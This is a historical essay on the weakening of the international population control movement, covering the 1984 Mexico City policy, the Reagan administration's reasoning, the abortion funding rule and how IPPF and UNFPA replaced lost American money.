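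In January 1973, *Roe v. Wade* struck down most state bans on abortion and gave opponents of abortion a national cause. Later that year Congress passed the Helms Amendment, named after Senator Jesse Helms, which barred the use of American foreign aid to pay for abortion as a method of family planning. The amendment covered only American money, so a foreign clinic could still take USAID's contraceptives and perform abortions with other funds. The rule that the White House announced in 1984 closed this gap.

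Anti-abortion groups were not satisfied with the amendment. Sharpless writes that they suspected USAID of secretly helping an "abortion industry" overseas. Many of the conservative Christian groups among them also opposed government support for contraception, so stricter accounting could not have satisfied them. As they gained power in the Republican Party, they got their position into its 1980 platform, on which Reagan ran. It supported a constitutional amendment to protect the unborn and backed efforts in Congress to restrict public money for abortion.

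According to Sharpless, Americans generally still approved of including family planning in foreign policy throughout this period, though they were deeply divided over abortion. The population controllers could cite that approval, but very few people chose a candidate because of it. The anti-abortion movement had members who did vote on abortion, and a party that wanted their votes.

### Economists and forecasters

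The economic case for population control was also losing support among specialists. The conclusions of Ansley Coale and Edgar Hoover's 1958 study of India had depended on assumptions about saving and productivity. As data improved during the 1970s, economists did not consistently find that countries with faster population growth had slower economic growth. Population growth might still have done harm that such comparisons could not detect, but advocates could no longer present that harm as established fact.

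Julian Simon, an American economist, went further in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). He accepted that an additional child is a cost at first, because someone has to feed and teach it. But the child grows up to work, and some children grow up to have ideas that everyone else can use. A larger population also makes larger markets, in which businesses can specialize and roads pay for themselves. If a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to find more of it or invent a substitute. Simon concluded that moderate population growth leaves people better off in the long run than no growth.

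The British economist Peter Bauer similarly argued that predictions of disaster in poor countries rested on a mistaken account of what makes economies succeed and of how people there behave. If parents understand what children cost and still want them, it isn't obvious that an outside expert should call the result a problem.

The benefits Simon predicted take a long time to arrive and depend on good institutions. A government that cannot pay for schools this year gets little help from the next generation's inventions, and a child who never learns to read is unlikely to make them. In 1986, a National Academy of Sciences panel on population growth and economic development concluded that slower population growth would benefit most developing countries, but that the effect was moderate and could not make up for bad economic policy. It found little support for fears that population growth would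 exhaust the world's minerals. The panel disagreed both with the Academy's own 1963 report, which had largely repeated Coale and Hoover, and with the White House's position since 1984 that population growth was neutral.

Paul Ehrlich's forecasts had done more visible damage. In *The Population Bomb* (1968) he wrote that nothing could prevent widespread famine in the next decade, and recommended that the United States stop sending food to countries that were "beyond hope", including India and Egypt. Merchant points out that Ehrlich did not try to test whether population growth caused the problems he blamed on it. Some famines did occur, including one in Bangladesh in 1974, but none on the scale he had forecast. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Cruelty Is the Point*, a hostile essay on his death, quotes him saying in 2023 that he had made some mistakes, "but no basic ones".

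When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the people who warned of it can sometimes say that their warnings prevented it. Ehrlich could not say this about the famines, because he had written that it was too late to prevent them. Sharpless describes how a decade without the predicted disaster vindicated people who had already been suspicious. Some of them later argued that the population problem had never existed, but one biologist's failed forecast doesn't show that.

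Many demographers thought from the start that Ehrlich was wrong, but they mostly said so to one another. A Population Council memorandum of 1970 described his organization, Zero Population Growth, as "a cult paying lip service to ecology". Merchant finds that most demographers kept quiet in public because they feared that an open quarrel would damage the wider movement, and probably also because popular alarm helped them raise money. A few objected openly. Notestein wrote in 1970 that he had been saying "nasty things about Ehrlich" in public, and in 1971 *Newsweek* quoted Conrad Taeuber, who supervised the 1970 census, as saying that economic and social factors threatened American life more than population growth did. But the objections Merchant records were mostly about pollution and social problems in the United States, so demographers had little earlier criticism to cite when the famines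 Ehrlich had predicted did not happen.

### Why Ford left

The Ford Foundation had been the movement's largest private backer. In 1966, when Ford's assets were at their peak, its annual population budget was $25 million. Its population grants then fell through the 1970s, and from 1981 to 1990 it had no formal population program. Some of the staff moved to a program on urban poverty that also dealt with the health of women and children. Ford's overseas offices kept making some population grants, including for contraceptive research and for training family planning program managers.

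Ford's explanation was that the program had achieved its goals, which included getting governments to adopt population policies, building up demography as a discipline, and persuading the United States and other governments to pay for family planning. Ford could fairly claim success on all three. By 1975 total funding for population work had reached about $200 million a year, most of it from governments, and a foundation has good reason to leave a field once richer funders have taken over.

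But those goals were about getting other people to act. Population growth had slowed in every region except Africa between the early 1960s and the late 1970s, but many demographers still thought it was far too fast. Someone who judged Ford's program by birth rates or poverty would not have called it finished.

Franklin Thomas, who became Ford's president in 1979, seems to have judged it that way. Elkind quotes an account by the historian Jennifer Brier, in which Thomas ended the population work because it had neither improved women's health nor found lasting solutions to poverty. This sounds like the opposite of Ford's explanation, but the two are compatible if the program had met the goals of the 1950s and Thomas cared about different ones.

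Ford's staff had been moving toward his view for years. Harkavy had hired Germain in the early 1970s although, or perhaps because, she criticized his program. She and about six feminists elsewhere in the foundation pressed for grants to improve women's education, income and legal position. They had evidence from Ford's Bangladesh office, which found that women kept using contraceptives much longer when the same program also looked after their health and their children's, and that delivering contraceptives to their homes had much less effect. Thomas then asked Germain and Susan Berresford, who later became Ford's president, to review what the foundation was doing for women.

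Support also weakened because the recession of the 1970s reduced Ford's assets, leaving it less to give for any purpose. John and Pat Caldwell, demographers who wrote a history of Ford's population work, add that specialists had begun to dispute the field's basic premises, that Americans had become uneasy about intervening in poor countries, and that the predicted catastrophes had not happened.

Ford's population grants had been falling for years before Thomas arrived, so he can explain why Ford closed the program but not why it had shrunk. The recession can explain the smaller grants, but not why Ford was giving more to women's organizations at the same time. Most likely, USAID's budget made Ford's money less necessary while Ford's own staff were losing faith in family planning as a remedy on its own. "Our goals have been met" was true, and it was also easier to tell old grantees than that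 the foundation no longer believed in the program. Ford started to increase its population grants again in 1984, after the Mexico City conference and famines in Africa, and opened a new program in 1991.

### Which pressures reached the White House

In 1984, Reagan's officials adopted a new rule on abortion and, separately, rejected the economic case for population control. The evidence linking pressures on the movement to either decision is much stronger for some pressures than for others.

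Opposition to abortion was the main cause. Sharpless attributes the reversal to conservative Christian lobbying groups and free-market economists, and he rules out the arguments of the left and of feminists as causes. His judgment fits the details. The new rule was about abortion, the Republican Party had committed itself to opposing abortion four years earlier, and the main US ally at Mexico City was the Vatican.

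Opposition to abortion could have produced the new rule on abortion funding by itself, since a government can refuse to fund abortion and still think that population growth is dangerous. But it doesn't explain why the White House called population growth neutral and blamed economic policy for poverty. The free-market economists Simon and Bauer had been making that argument, and it suited an administration that already wanted less government in the economy. They probably gave officials a respectable reason for something that many of them were inclined to believe.

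China's program is a plausible third cause. The White House condemned coercion in its July statement, and Elkind describes the one-child policy as a lightning rod for American conservatives. But the rule on abortion applied to private organizations worldwide, most of which had nothing to do with China. India's Emergency is a much less plausible cause, because it had ended seven years earlier and American support for family planning abroad had continued to grow afterward.

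The failed famine forecasts weakened support indirectly, by making it easier for opponents to dismiss the whole subject. The economists would have had their data even without those forecasts.

Little evidence connects the decision with Ford's exit or Rockefeller's speech. The patrons' doubts may have left the movement with fewer confident defenders, but some remained. House Democrats resisted the administration's cuts, and career officials at USAID and the State Department stayed loyal to the old policy. Sharpless finds that they kept American money flowing to family planning projects through most of the 1980s.

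The 1974 Bucharest conference ranks last among these causes because positions had changed by 1984. Many governments that had resented American pressure in 1974 now had their own family planning programs and wanted help with them, and their leaders were dismayed when the United States lost interest. In Mexico City in 1984, the American delegation told them that economic policy mattered more than birth rates. Poor countries had made a similar argument to the Americans in 1974, but they had been asking for a fairer share of the world's wealth, while the Reagan administration was recommending free markets.

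## What the 1984 reversal took away and what it left

On 15 May 1984, less than three months before the Mexico City conference, the State Department's school for diplomats held a symposium on population. The program is in the Reagan Library's *United Nations Population, Aid, Abortion (6)* folder. The speakers included Steven Sinding, who ran USAID's population office; George Zeidenstein, the president of the Population Council; Rafael Salas, the head of UNFPA; and Sharon Camp of the Population Crisis Committee, the advocacy group that later became PAI. The movement could still fill a government event with its own people, but the White House was already writing a new policy without them.

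The White House had asked James Buckley, a former senator from New York who opposed abortion, to lead the American delegation to Mexico City. On 7 May he replied that he could not yet decide. He had read a draft population statement by the White House Office of Policy Development and the National Security Council staff, had proposed changes, and thought it carried the right message. Other departments now had to review it, and he worried that this was "a process which, unfortunately, can prove endless" unless someone forced a decision. He also complained about the symposium, and wrote that it would be naive to give the preparatory work to anyone with serious reservations about the administration's policy.

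### The fight over the draft

National Security Council staff sent the draft to the State Department on 30 May and asked for comments within two weeks. It was harsher than the policy Reagan's officials finally announced, because it would have ended American support for governments, as well as private groups, that advocated abortion as a means of population control. A draft greeting from Reagan to the conference, apparently dated the same day, still gave the old justification for the aid, that unprecedented population growth affected economic and social development.

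Press cuttings in the Reagan Library's *Population Control* folder, from the files of Reagan's adviser Edwin Meese, describe the June argument. The New York Times reported that the draft could cost other countries and organizations as much as $100 million of the $240 million the United States gave each year. USAID, under its administrator Peter McPherson, told the White House that the change would be "unnecessarily" controversial. It suggested backing a resolution in favor of family planning that helps women avoid abortions. The resolution would put a UN population conference on record for the first time as not favoring abortion. The State Department wrote its own paper, which mostly restated the existing policy.

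Both sides lobbied over the draft. Two former senators with ties to the Population Crisis Committee, one from each party, called its philosophy "fundamentalist". Gary Curran of the American Life Lobby, an anti-abortion group, called the dispute a "war for the heart and soul of the president". He also wrote to James Baker, the White House chief of staff, pointing out that some members of the British Parliament wanted to suspend Britain's grant to IPPF, the worldwide federation of family planning associations. The timing also helped Curran's side. The Republican convention was to open a week after the conference, and one Reagan aide said that nobody wanted to have to explain the American position to delegates with strong views on abortion.

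Several House Republicans, including Jack Kemp and Christopher Smith, warned Baker that the foreign aid bill would fail if the policy spared UNFPA. The Washington Times then reported that Baker and McPherson had privately agreed to spare both UNFPA and foreign governments. The White House did not confirm this, but the final policy exempted governments and let UNFPA stay eligible if it gave assurances about its work.

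The drafters also softened the economic claim. They first wrote that more people "do not mean less growth", but changed this to "do not necessarily mean less growth" in the final text, which Congress's auditors quote in GAO's *Foreign Assistance* (1990).

A White House personnel memo dated 13 July, the same date as the final statement, lists the delegation, with Buckley as chairman and McPherson as a senior adviser. The vice-chairman was Alan Keyes, the 33-year-old American representative on the UN's Economic and Social Council, who had a Harvard doctorate in government. His résumé shows little work on population beyond a summer job with demographic data in Boston. Other members were Ben Wattenberg, an author at the American Enterprise Institute, and Danny Boggs, who had worked on the administration's response to *Global 2000*, a Carter-era report that warned about resources and the environment.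 The list does not include any member of Congress or Richard Benedick, the State Department's coordinator for population affairs, who had spoken at the May symposium.

### The administration's reasons

The drafters agreed with the population control movement that the world's population could not grow exponentially forever, but disagreed about what to do. In their account, populations in poor countries had surged because vaccines, emergency relief and better farming had successfully saved millions of lives. The surge became a crisis because governments fixed farm prices, taxed new industries heavily and left economic decisions to planners, so ordinary people had little chance to better themselves. They also argued that a loss of faith in science and material progress had led people in the West to believe "doomsday scenarios". The drafters pointed out that families in rich countries had chosen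 to have fewer children as their prospects improved, in most cases before any government wanted them to. They expected the same to happen in poor countries if those countries freed their economies.

This was a serious argument, and it resembled the developing countries' case at Bucharest that development lowers birth rates. But it offered little to a government whose country already had more children than school places. The drafters conceded that "immediate population pressures" might justify short-term programs but did not say when.

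On abortion, they cited the UN's 1959 Declaration of the Rights of the Child, which calls for legal protection both before and after birth. Reagan had also been hearing from religious critics. In February 1984 he told the president of the Latin American bishops' conference, who had written to him the previous August, that he had requested a review of USAID's work in the region. He promised more support for natural family planning, which avoids contraceptives, and wrote that the programs must rest on "voluntarism and respect for the value and dignity of each human life".

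Supporters of the new rule on abortion funding also argued that money is interchangeable, so an organization that gets its contraceptives from the United States can spend what it saves on abortions, even if it keeps separate accounts (summarized in Nowels 2005, *Population Assistance and Family Planning Programs*). The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it applies equally to foreign governments, which the rule exempted.

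Other conservatives attacked the programs for different reasons. The economist Julian Simon, who thought population growth beneficial in the long run, wrote about the conference for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group. Simon (1984) noted that it was costing millions, much of it from American taxpayers. A month later the foundation published *The United Nations' Flawed Population Policy* (1984) by the consultant Peter Huessy. His view was close to the opposite of calling population growth neutral, since he accepted that there was a population explosion and thought UNFPA was failing to stop it. Huessy argued that couples in most poor countries wanted four to six children, so free contraceptives would only help them to have the large families they wanted. He preferred incentives for small families, as in Singapore and South Korea.

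Huessy compared birth rates before and after UNFPA's programs began. In Bangladesh the rate was 46 births per thousand people in 1974 and still 46 around 1980. In Mexico it fell by 5 between 1972 and 1980, but it had already fallen by 6 in the previous eight years. These figures cast doubt on UNFPA's effect, but they can't show what would have happened without it. Some of the cases are also unfair tests of the programs. UNFPA had committed less than $6 million to Nigeria since 1971, mostly for computers and a fertility survey, so it was unreasonable to expect the birth rate to fall as a result.

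### What the word "neutral" removed

Since the 1960s, the main argument for the American program had been that population growth makes countries poorer, so slowing it is a form of economic aid. If growth is neutral, the United States has no economic reason to want fewer births abroad. It may still want to help women avoid dangerous pregnancies or help couples have the number of children they choose. Those aims justify supplying contraceptives to people who ask for them, but not telling a reluctant government that its birth rate is too high.

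When the General Accounting Office (GAO) reviewed USAID's program in 1989, officials told its auditors that the agency no longer raised slower population growth with governments that had not already committed to it. USAID also had no projects to persuade people to have smaller families. Its main 1985 planning document discussed "unmanageable population pressures" without mentioning lower growth as a goal. In its funding requests to Congress for fiscal 1989 and 1990, USAID cited the right of families to choose, the health of mothers and children, and the prevention of abortions.

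But Congress had never changed the law, which since 1973 had authorized the program "to reduce the rate of population growth", among other aims. GAO described USAID's officials as caught between this law and a White House that considered population growth neutral. In its formal reply, the agency insisted that lower population growth was still one of its main objectives, although its officials had consistently told the auditors otherwise during the review.

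The 1984 statement probably confirmed this change more than it caused it. GAO dates the new approach to the early 1980s, and one senior official said that USAID had worded its 1982 population policy so broadly that it did not need revising after Mexico City. USAID's staff also maintained that the projects stayed the same, and women at clinics probably did get the same pills, though the official reason for supplying them had changed.

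### How the abortion rule worked

The second move, the condition on abortion, took effect on 1 January 1985. *International Family Planning*, a 2001 review by the Congressional Research Service, explains how USAID applied it.

Suppose a private family planning association in India, where abortion was legal, received $100,000 a year of USAID money through the Pathfinder Fund, an American organization, and $50,000 from Sweden. Suppose it spent $2,000 of the Swedish money on telling women where they could get an abortion. Under the Helms Amendment of 1973, the association only had to keep the American money in a separate account and spend none of it on abortion.

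Under the new rule, Pathfinder could not make its next grant until the association certified in writing that it did not perform or "actively promote" abortion as a method of family planning, and would not do so during the grant. It also had to promise not to fund any other group that did. The association had to either stop the counseling that Sweden was paying for or lose the whole $100,000, although it had spent no American money on abortion. If it signed and then broke its promise, Pathfinder had to end the grant.

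USAID's definition of "actively promote," as the agency restated it in 2001, included counseling that gave information about the benefits and availability of abortion, public information campaigns, and lobbying a government to legalize abortion or keep it legal. The rule treated an abortion to protect a woman's physical or mental health as family planning, but it allowed abortion after rape or incest or to save the woman's life. Doctors could treat the complications of any abortion, and counselors could answer a question from a pregnant woman who had already decided to have a legal abortion.

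The rule applied in full only to foreign private organizations, which were neither governments nor protected by the American Constitution. The Indian government could provide abortions itself and still get USAID's help with contraception, as long as it kept the American money separate. Officials explained that withholding aid from a government might look like an attempt to change another country's laws. Pathfinder, as an American organization, could spend its own money on abortion abroad. According to critics, government lawyers had warned that a court would probably strike down such a restriction on Americans as a violation of free speech.

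### IPPF and UNFPA

IPPF was the best-known organization to refuse. It had been getting $11 million to $12 million a year from USAID, and its leaders said they could not have complied even if they had wanted to, because IPPF's constitution barred the central office from deciding what services its member associations offered. They put its abortion-related work at about $400,000, or 0.77 percent of its budget. The Christian Science Monitor's *People vs resources* reported that IPPF supported programs in ten countries where abortion was legal.

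USAID had planned to give IPPF an $11.5 million grant and $5 million in contraceptives and other supplies in fiscal 1985, together about a quarter of the federation's budget. It eventually delivered the supplies but withheld the grant. McPherson promised to spend the money on family planning through other organizations, and said that African countries would receive about $1 million more as a result.

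The Congressional Research Service could not find records showing where the money went. In fiscal 1985 the Pathfinder Fund got $12 million instead of a planned $7 million, and the Population Council got $5.8 million instead of $3.4 million. But Congress had given USAID $40 million more than it requested that year, so the agency could have paid for those increases without IPPF's money.

UNFPA lost its U.S. funding in two stages because of China. In the summer of 1984 the administration held back $19 million, half of that year's contribution, while it sought assurances that UNFPA had no part in abortion or coercion. The Christian Science Monitor's *Politics crowds in on population talks* reports that after members of Congress pressed the White House, the administration and UNFPA made a deal in a Mexico City hotel room during the conference. Salas released a letter, his fifth set of assurances,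 but UNFPA changed none of its activities. A few minutes after Buckley announced the payment, six House members, including James Scheuer, who had chaired Ravenholt's hearing, held an event in the same hotel to criticize the new policy.

The second stage began in 1985, when Congress passed the Kemp-Kasten amendment, named after Representative Jack Kemp and Senator Robert Kasten. It prohibited American money for any organization that, in the president's judgment, supported or took part "in the management" of a program of forced abortion or involuntary sterilization. The president could object to other help that an organization gave to such a program, even if it had not paid for a forced abortion. The 1984 White House policy had asked UNFPA for assurances, which Salas could give in a letter. Under the amendment, a letter was not enough if the president judged that UNFPA's work in China helped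 to run the program there.

USAID then withheld $10 million of the $46 million that Congress had set aside for UNFPA in fiscal 1985. Officials argued that any support for the Chinese program "gives the appearance of condoning its practices". In 1986 the United States gave UNFPA nothing and spent most of the $25 million originally allocated to the fund on other family planning work. According to Nowels, American payments had made up nearly a third of UNFPA's annual budget. They did not resume until 1993.

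### Whether the money rose or fell

The administration said its commitment to family planning abroad had not shrunk, while critics accused it of cutting the budget, and each was right about some years. The table combines figures from several documents. Most are amounts Congress appropriated, but the 1988 figure is what USAID spent, including money from other aid accounts. The 1985-dollar column adjusts each total by the US consumer price index, using 1988 prices for the late-1980s average. The amounts for IPPF and UNFPA are USAID's, as the Congressional Research Service reports them.

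| Fiscal year | Total, $ million | Total in 1985 dollars | To IPPF | To UNFPA | Source of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 100 | 200 | – | – | Ravenholt |
| About 1981 | Just over 200 | About 240 | 12.0 | 35.0 | Heritage Foundation |
| 1984 | 240 | 249 | 11.0 | 40.2 | Reagan Library |
| 1985 | 290 | 290 | 0 | 36.0 | Congressional Research Service |
| 1986 | 250 | 245 | 0 | 0 | Congressional Research Service |
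| 1987 | 235 | 223 | 0 | 0 | Congressional Research Service |
| 1988 | 247 | 225 | 0 | 0 | GAO |
| Late 1980s, yearly average | About 280 | About 255 | 0 | 0 after 1985 | Nowels |

Total population aid rose by more than 40 percent from Reagan's first year to fiscal 1985, or by about a fifth after inflation. It was the highest of his presidency that year, when the abortion rule took effect. Over the next two years it fell by 19 percent, or 23 percent after inflation. From 1981 to 1987, it rose in current dollars but fell slightly after inflation.

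Nowels's average for the late 1980s looks too high compared with the appropriations for 1986 and 1987. He may have included money from other USAID accounts, which, according to GAO, added about $215 million for family planning over ten years. Adding a tenth of that to each appropriation from 1985 to 1987 gives an average of $280 million.

The decline after 1985 is poor evidence that the White House wanted to abolish the program. Congress was cutting all foreign aid to meet the deficit targets of the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings law. USAID asked for $250 million for each year from 1985 to 1987, but Congress gave it less in 1987, possibly to pay for a child survival program whose budget had tripled. In 1986 population aid still made up 16.3 percent of USAID's development spending, about the same share as in the early 1980s. But because of inflation, asking for the same sum every year meant accepting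 a gradual cut.

Elkind describes the reversal as a withdrawal by the movement's largest funder. This is accurate for IPPF and UNFPA, which together received about a fifth of American population aid in 1984, but misleading for that aid as a whole. In 1990 GAO still called the United States the foremost source of population aid. The program's funding may also have peaked long before Reagan took office. If Ravenholt was right that it had nearly $125 million in 1972, that was about $320 million in 1985 dollars, more than any total in the table.

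### What the movement lost and kept

The population control movement had supporters in several of the places where people decide or pay for policy, and the 1984 reversal affected those places very differently.

| Arena | Lost | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| White House | The president's support for the claim that population growth keeps countries poor; a say in who spoke for the United States | Requests for $250 million a year; a hearing for USAID's objections |
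| Congress | The vote to overturn the abortion rule; UNFPA's protection, through Kemp-Kasten | Most of the budget; a law that still aimed at slower population growth |
| USAID staff | The freedom to press reluctant governments about birth rates | Their projects and most of their grantees |
| United Nations | American money for UNFPA from 1986 | A conference document that treated population as central to development |
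| Foreign governments | American backing for the economic case | Direct American aid, even where abortion was legal |
| Foundations | Nothing because of 1984; Ford had closed its program earlier | The Rockefeller Foundation's research grants; rising population grants from Ford |
| Public opinion | No clear loss | General approval of the aid |

Foreign governments were the movement's strongest remaining supporters. By 1984, according to Elkind, 123 of the UN's 157 member states promoted family planning. That was a larger share than in 1976, though the two counts may not use the same definition. At Mexico City the American delegation did not try to persuade other countries of its view of population growth, and few would have agreed. The delegation even repeated the American commitment to family planning aid. Other governments later gave more money in response to the American cuts, but not enough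 to offset them.

The foundations had much less to give. The Rockefeller Foundation kept paying for research on contraceptives, including the implant Norplant, and in 1983 it started funding studies of how women's status affects the number of children they have.

The American public also still favored the aid, according to Elkind. He gives no percentages, so it is hard to say how strong the support was or whether people had thought much about the question. But it did little to change White House policy. Jason Finkle, a University of Michigan specialist in population politics, told the Los Angeles Times in 1994 that there was "a close nexus between domestic politics and the American position on population". Analysts told the paper that the Reagan and Clinton administrations were appealing to different constituencies.

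The movement kept some elite access, even at the White House. McPherson got his meetings with Baker and probably saved the aid to foreign governments. But the movement lost its influence over decisions that a president can make without Congress. Reagan could change what American delegates said abroad and attach conditions to USAID's grants, and federal courts rejected three challenges to the abortion rule. Congress controlled the budget, so the movement's allies there could protect the total. They could not easily protect particular recipients, because a law to overturn the rule needed the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

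Opponents of the policy in Congress didn't always have even a simple majority. In April 1985 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to stop the administration from denying money to groups that supported voluntary family planning. The full House voted 234 to 189 to replace that provision with one that let the president deny the money. The Senate voted to forbid stricter conditions for private groups than for governments, and negotiators from the two chambers left the subject out of the final bill. In 1991 both chambers passed versions of the Senate's 1985 provision, and their negotiators kept it in the joint bill even though President George H. W. Bush threatened a veto. The House rejected the joint bill, so Bush never had to veto it.

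## How the organizations survived the loss of American money

The main organizations of the population control movement all survived the 1984 reversal, even IPPF and UNFPA, which lost their American money. But an organization can survive, with staff, income and work to do, after its work stops serving its original purpose. This had already happened at USAID, which went on supplying contraceptives after its officials stopped pressing reluctant governments about birth rates.

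### Refusing the rule or signing it

IPPF refused the abortion rule before it knew how it would manage without American money. In late November 1984 it met privately with its donor governments, and the American officials there could not confirm whether the United States would pay anything the next year. IPPF then adopted an emergency budget that cut its planned spending of about $55 million by 30 percent. The Press' *People-planners say U.S. forcing service cuts* (1984), a Reuter report in a New Zealand newspaper, quotes Frances Dennis, IPPF's information director. She expected IPPF to close many field clinics and to cut grants to local associations by $7 million, almost a quarter. She said IPPF would not drop its abortion-related work because it was defending "a principle of independence" that let countries decide their own programs.

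IPPF's refusal to sign applied only to its central office in London, and its member associations could sign for themselves. In 1991 Representative Christopher Smith, citing USAID, said that about 400 foreign organizations had signed, including 44 IPPF affiliates. IPPF had 107 member associations at about that time, so roughly two in five had become eligible for American money through other channels while the central office went without it.

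Few foreign organizations seem to have followed London's example. In 1986 Peter McPherson, USAID's administrator, told a House panel that there had been a "few other cases" but could name only one, a Brazilian group called SOS. He may not have known of them all, because American grantees collected the signatures and USAID usually had no direct contact with the groups that refused.

Most of the large American grantees protested and then signed. The Population Council did so and stayed eligible for USAID money throughout the Reagan and Bush years.

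### Obeying more than the rule

In 1990 USAID commissioned John Blane and Matthew Friedman to study how the rule was working. According to the Congressional Research Service, their study, *Mexico city policy* (1990), found that the organizations it examined had fully complied. It also found that project managers in parts of Bangladesh, Turkey, Brazil, Pakistan and Kenya had imposed restrictions that the rule did not contain. Some had misunderstood the rule, but more often they had gone too far on purpose, because they feared that an accidental breach would cost them their grant.

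Population groups in Washington had made the same complaint with more alarming examples. They claimed some foreign organizations had stopped collecting data on abortion, given up medical textbooks that discussed it, or ended research that the rule allowed. Blane and Friedman thought the misunderstandings had made little difference to most projects, especially where abortion was illegal anyway. USAID paid for the study, so its finding of full compliance deserves some caution. But the agency had no obvious reason to want the finding about excessive restrictions, which made its rule look badly written.

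The managers' behavior made sense given their incentives. Suppose another donor offers the Indian association that gets $100,000 a year from USAID a further $3,000 to train nurses to treat women injured by unsafe abortions. The rule permitted this. But if the director thinks there is a one in twenty chance that someone will mistake the training for promotion of abortion, her expected loss is $5,000 in USAID money, and she will turn the offer down. Nobody at USAID will complain that she was too strict, and the women who would have received better care have no say in the decision.

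The way USAID applied the rule made this worse. The standard contract clause didn't assure a group that it could correct an honest mistake and keep its grant. Guidance also had to pass from USAID to an American grantee, then to a national association, then to clinic workers, some of whom could not read well.

There was too little supervision to explain the caution. USAID could end a grant, so it didn't need to inspect often. It had the right to inspect a foreign group's records and to send investigators into the community the group served, but Richard Bissell, an assistant administrator, told a House panel in 1989 that he did not think oversight was especially rigorous. Faye Wattleton of the Planned Parenthood Federation of America testified that USAID had never contacted her organization about a possible violation.

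Researchers have since reported similar behavior under later versions of the rule. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, reviewed 71 studies and lists over-implementation and a "chilling effect" among the rule's reported impacts. Only nine of the studies cover the Reagan years and ten the first Bush presidency, so Blane and Friedman's work is still unusually important for understanding the original rule.

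### Going to court

Opponents of the rule brought three lawsuits. The DKT Memorial Fund filed one, and the Pathfinder Fund, the Population Council and the Association for Voluntary Surgical Contraception jointly filed another. Pathfinder and its fellow plaintiffs took little financial risk because they had already signed the clauses, so USAID kept paying them while their lawyers argued that the clauses were illegal.

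The third plaintiff, the Planned Parenthood Federation of America, had not signed. Its international division, Family Planning International Assistance (FPIA), had made an agreement with USAID in May 1983, before the rule existed, that ran until December 1987. Planned Parenthood sued before it expired. A district court dismissed the case, but an appeals court found that it raised constitutional questions and sent it back. The appeals court also told the two sides to negotiate a new grant without the abortion clauses, to last until the case was resolved.

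FPIA therefore received about $23 million from USAID in fiscal years 1988 to 1990 without accepting the rule. In September 1990 the court rejected Planned Parenthood's constitutional claims, and USAID ended FPIA's eligibility. The lawsuit had kept USAID funding going for almost three years, though at less than the roughly $14 million a year FPIA was used to. When President Clinton removed the rule in 1993, FPIA didn't apply for new USAID grants.

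### Replacing American money

IPPF and UNFPA had to replace the American money mainly with money from other governments, because private foundations provided too small a share of the total to fill the gap. *External Funding for Population Programs In Developing Countries, 1982-1985* (Nortman 1988) found that 93 percent of the outside money committed to these programs came from the public sector.

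Britain was among the governments that increased their funding. In January 1985 a member of Parliament asked Timothy Raison, the minister for overseas aid, to take the American withdrawal into account. Raison answered that Britain was raising its grant to IPPF from £3 million to £3.75 million and was "doing our bit" (Hansard, 1985). By March he had raised it again, to £4.5 million (Hansard, 1985, second entry). The total increase was roughly $2 million at the exchange rate of the time, about a sixth of the $11.5 million grant that IPPF had lost.

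Britain kept increasing its contribution to the International Planned Parenthood Federation. Hansard's *International Planned Parenthood* puts the contribution at £6.5 million by 1988. Although Margaret Thatcher's government was one of Reagan's closest allies, its minister Chris Patten said the growing support reflected "our confidence in its work".

IPPF's accounts show how far such donors had filled the gap (Bascuñán Edwards and Mahler 1990). Its income was $67.1 million in 1988 and $68.4 million in 1989, with no contribution listed from the American government. In 1989 Japan gave $14.7 million, Sweden $11.5 million, Britain $10.3 million, and Canada and Norway more than $6 million each.

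The 1984 budget of $55 million was worth about $66 million in 1989 prices, so by this measure IPPF had fully recovered within five years. But if the $16.5 million IPPF had expected from USAID was a quarter of its budget, the total before the cut was about $66 million, or $79 million in 1989 prices, and by that measure IPPF was still smaller than before the cut. Exchange rates also helped, because the dollar fell sharply against the yen and the European currencies after 1985, which made the same Japanese or Swedish grant look larger in accounts kept in dollars.

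Some clinics did not share in the recovery. Mahler wrote that many local associations were running programs on funds that were shrinking after inflation, while demand for their services grew.

UNFPA had started to find other donors before it lost American funding. According to a Heritage Foundation paper that attacked its record, the American share of its support had dropped from as much as 85 percent to about a quarter of a $150 million budget by 1984. Between 1979 and 1982, West Germany and Japan raised their contributions by 65 percent, and the United States by 14 percent. UNFPA's income in 1988, without any American money, was at least $172 million according to United Nations accounts, about the same as its 1984 budget after inflation. Britain tripled its annual contribution, from £3 million in 1983/84 to £9 million in 1992/93, according to Hansard (1995).

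Other donors could not easily replace everything the United States had provided. In November 1989 Mahler complained about the development of new contraceptives, which the United States had led for decades. He called the lack of American leadership in reproduction "a disaster", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Role in Contraception Hit*.

When American money returned in 1993, it mattered less than before. USAID gave IPPF $13.2 million that year. *A bold new plan from the leadership of International Planned Parenthood* (2023), an article on the strategy IPPF adopted in the early 1990s, reports an annual budget of $85 million, with contributions from about twenty governments. The American grant was thus around 15 percent of the budget. The change was greater at UNFPA, where the United States had provided nearly a third of the regular budget before 1986 but later provided about 8 percent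 in the years when it contributed (Congressional Research Service, 2004).

So UNFPA was better prepared when the United States stopped paying again in the 2000s. In 2005 it received $350 million for its regular budget, the most in its history, from a record 171 countries. UNFPA (2006) called the figure provisional. An Asian diplomat told the news agency IPS that UNFPA had "survived the U.S. onslaught". Most of the 171 countries gave small sums, but having so many donors made it harder to describe UNFPA as the project of a few rich governments.

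IPPF still depended on elites, however. In 1989, 88 percent of its income came from unrestricted government grants, and Japan, Sweden and Britain supplied more than half. It had replaced one dominant patron with several large ones, any of which could also leave. Britain had stopped funding IPPF by 2017, and IPPF said that Norway, Sweden and Denmark had given more that year to help cover the loss of British and American money.

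### Working through Congress

As an American organization, the Population Crisis Committee had nothing to sign, but it had lost the argument in the White House. It put more of its effort into Congress, where the movement still had allies. In March 1985 Sharon Camp told a Senate committee that IPPF was not just one of many private organizations USAID could use, because it represented the family planning associations of the developing world. She argued about the quality of the aid, which was a better point than its quantity while Congress was still appropriating more than the White House requested.

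Congress never overturned the rule. Mahler told IPPF's members that at the end of 1989 President George H. W. Bush had vetoed a Senate attempt to restore American money to international agencies. But friendly members of Congress could still hold hearings and order investigations. Senator Patrick Leahy, who chaired the subcommittee on foreign aid spending, asked for the 1990 audit that found USAID neglecting the goal of lower population growth. For that audit, GAO interviewed people from the Population Crisis Committee, the Population Council and IPPF's office in New York.

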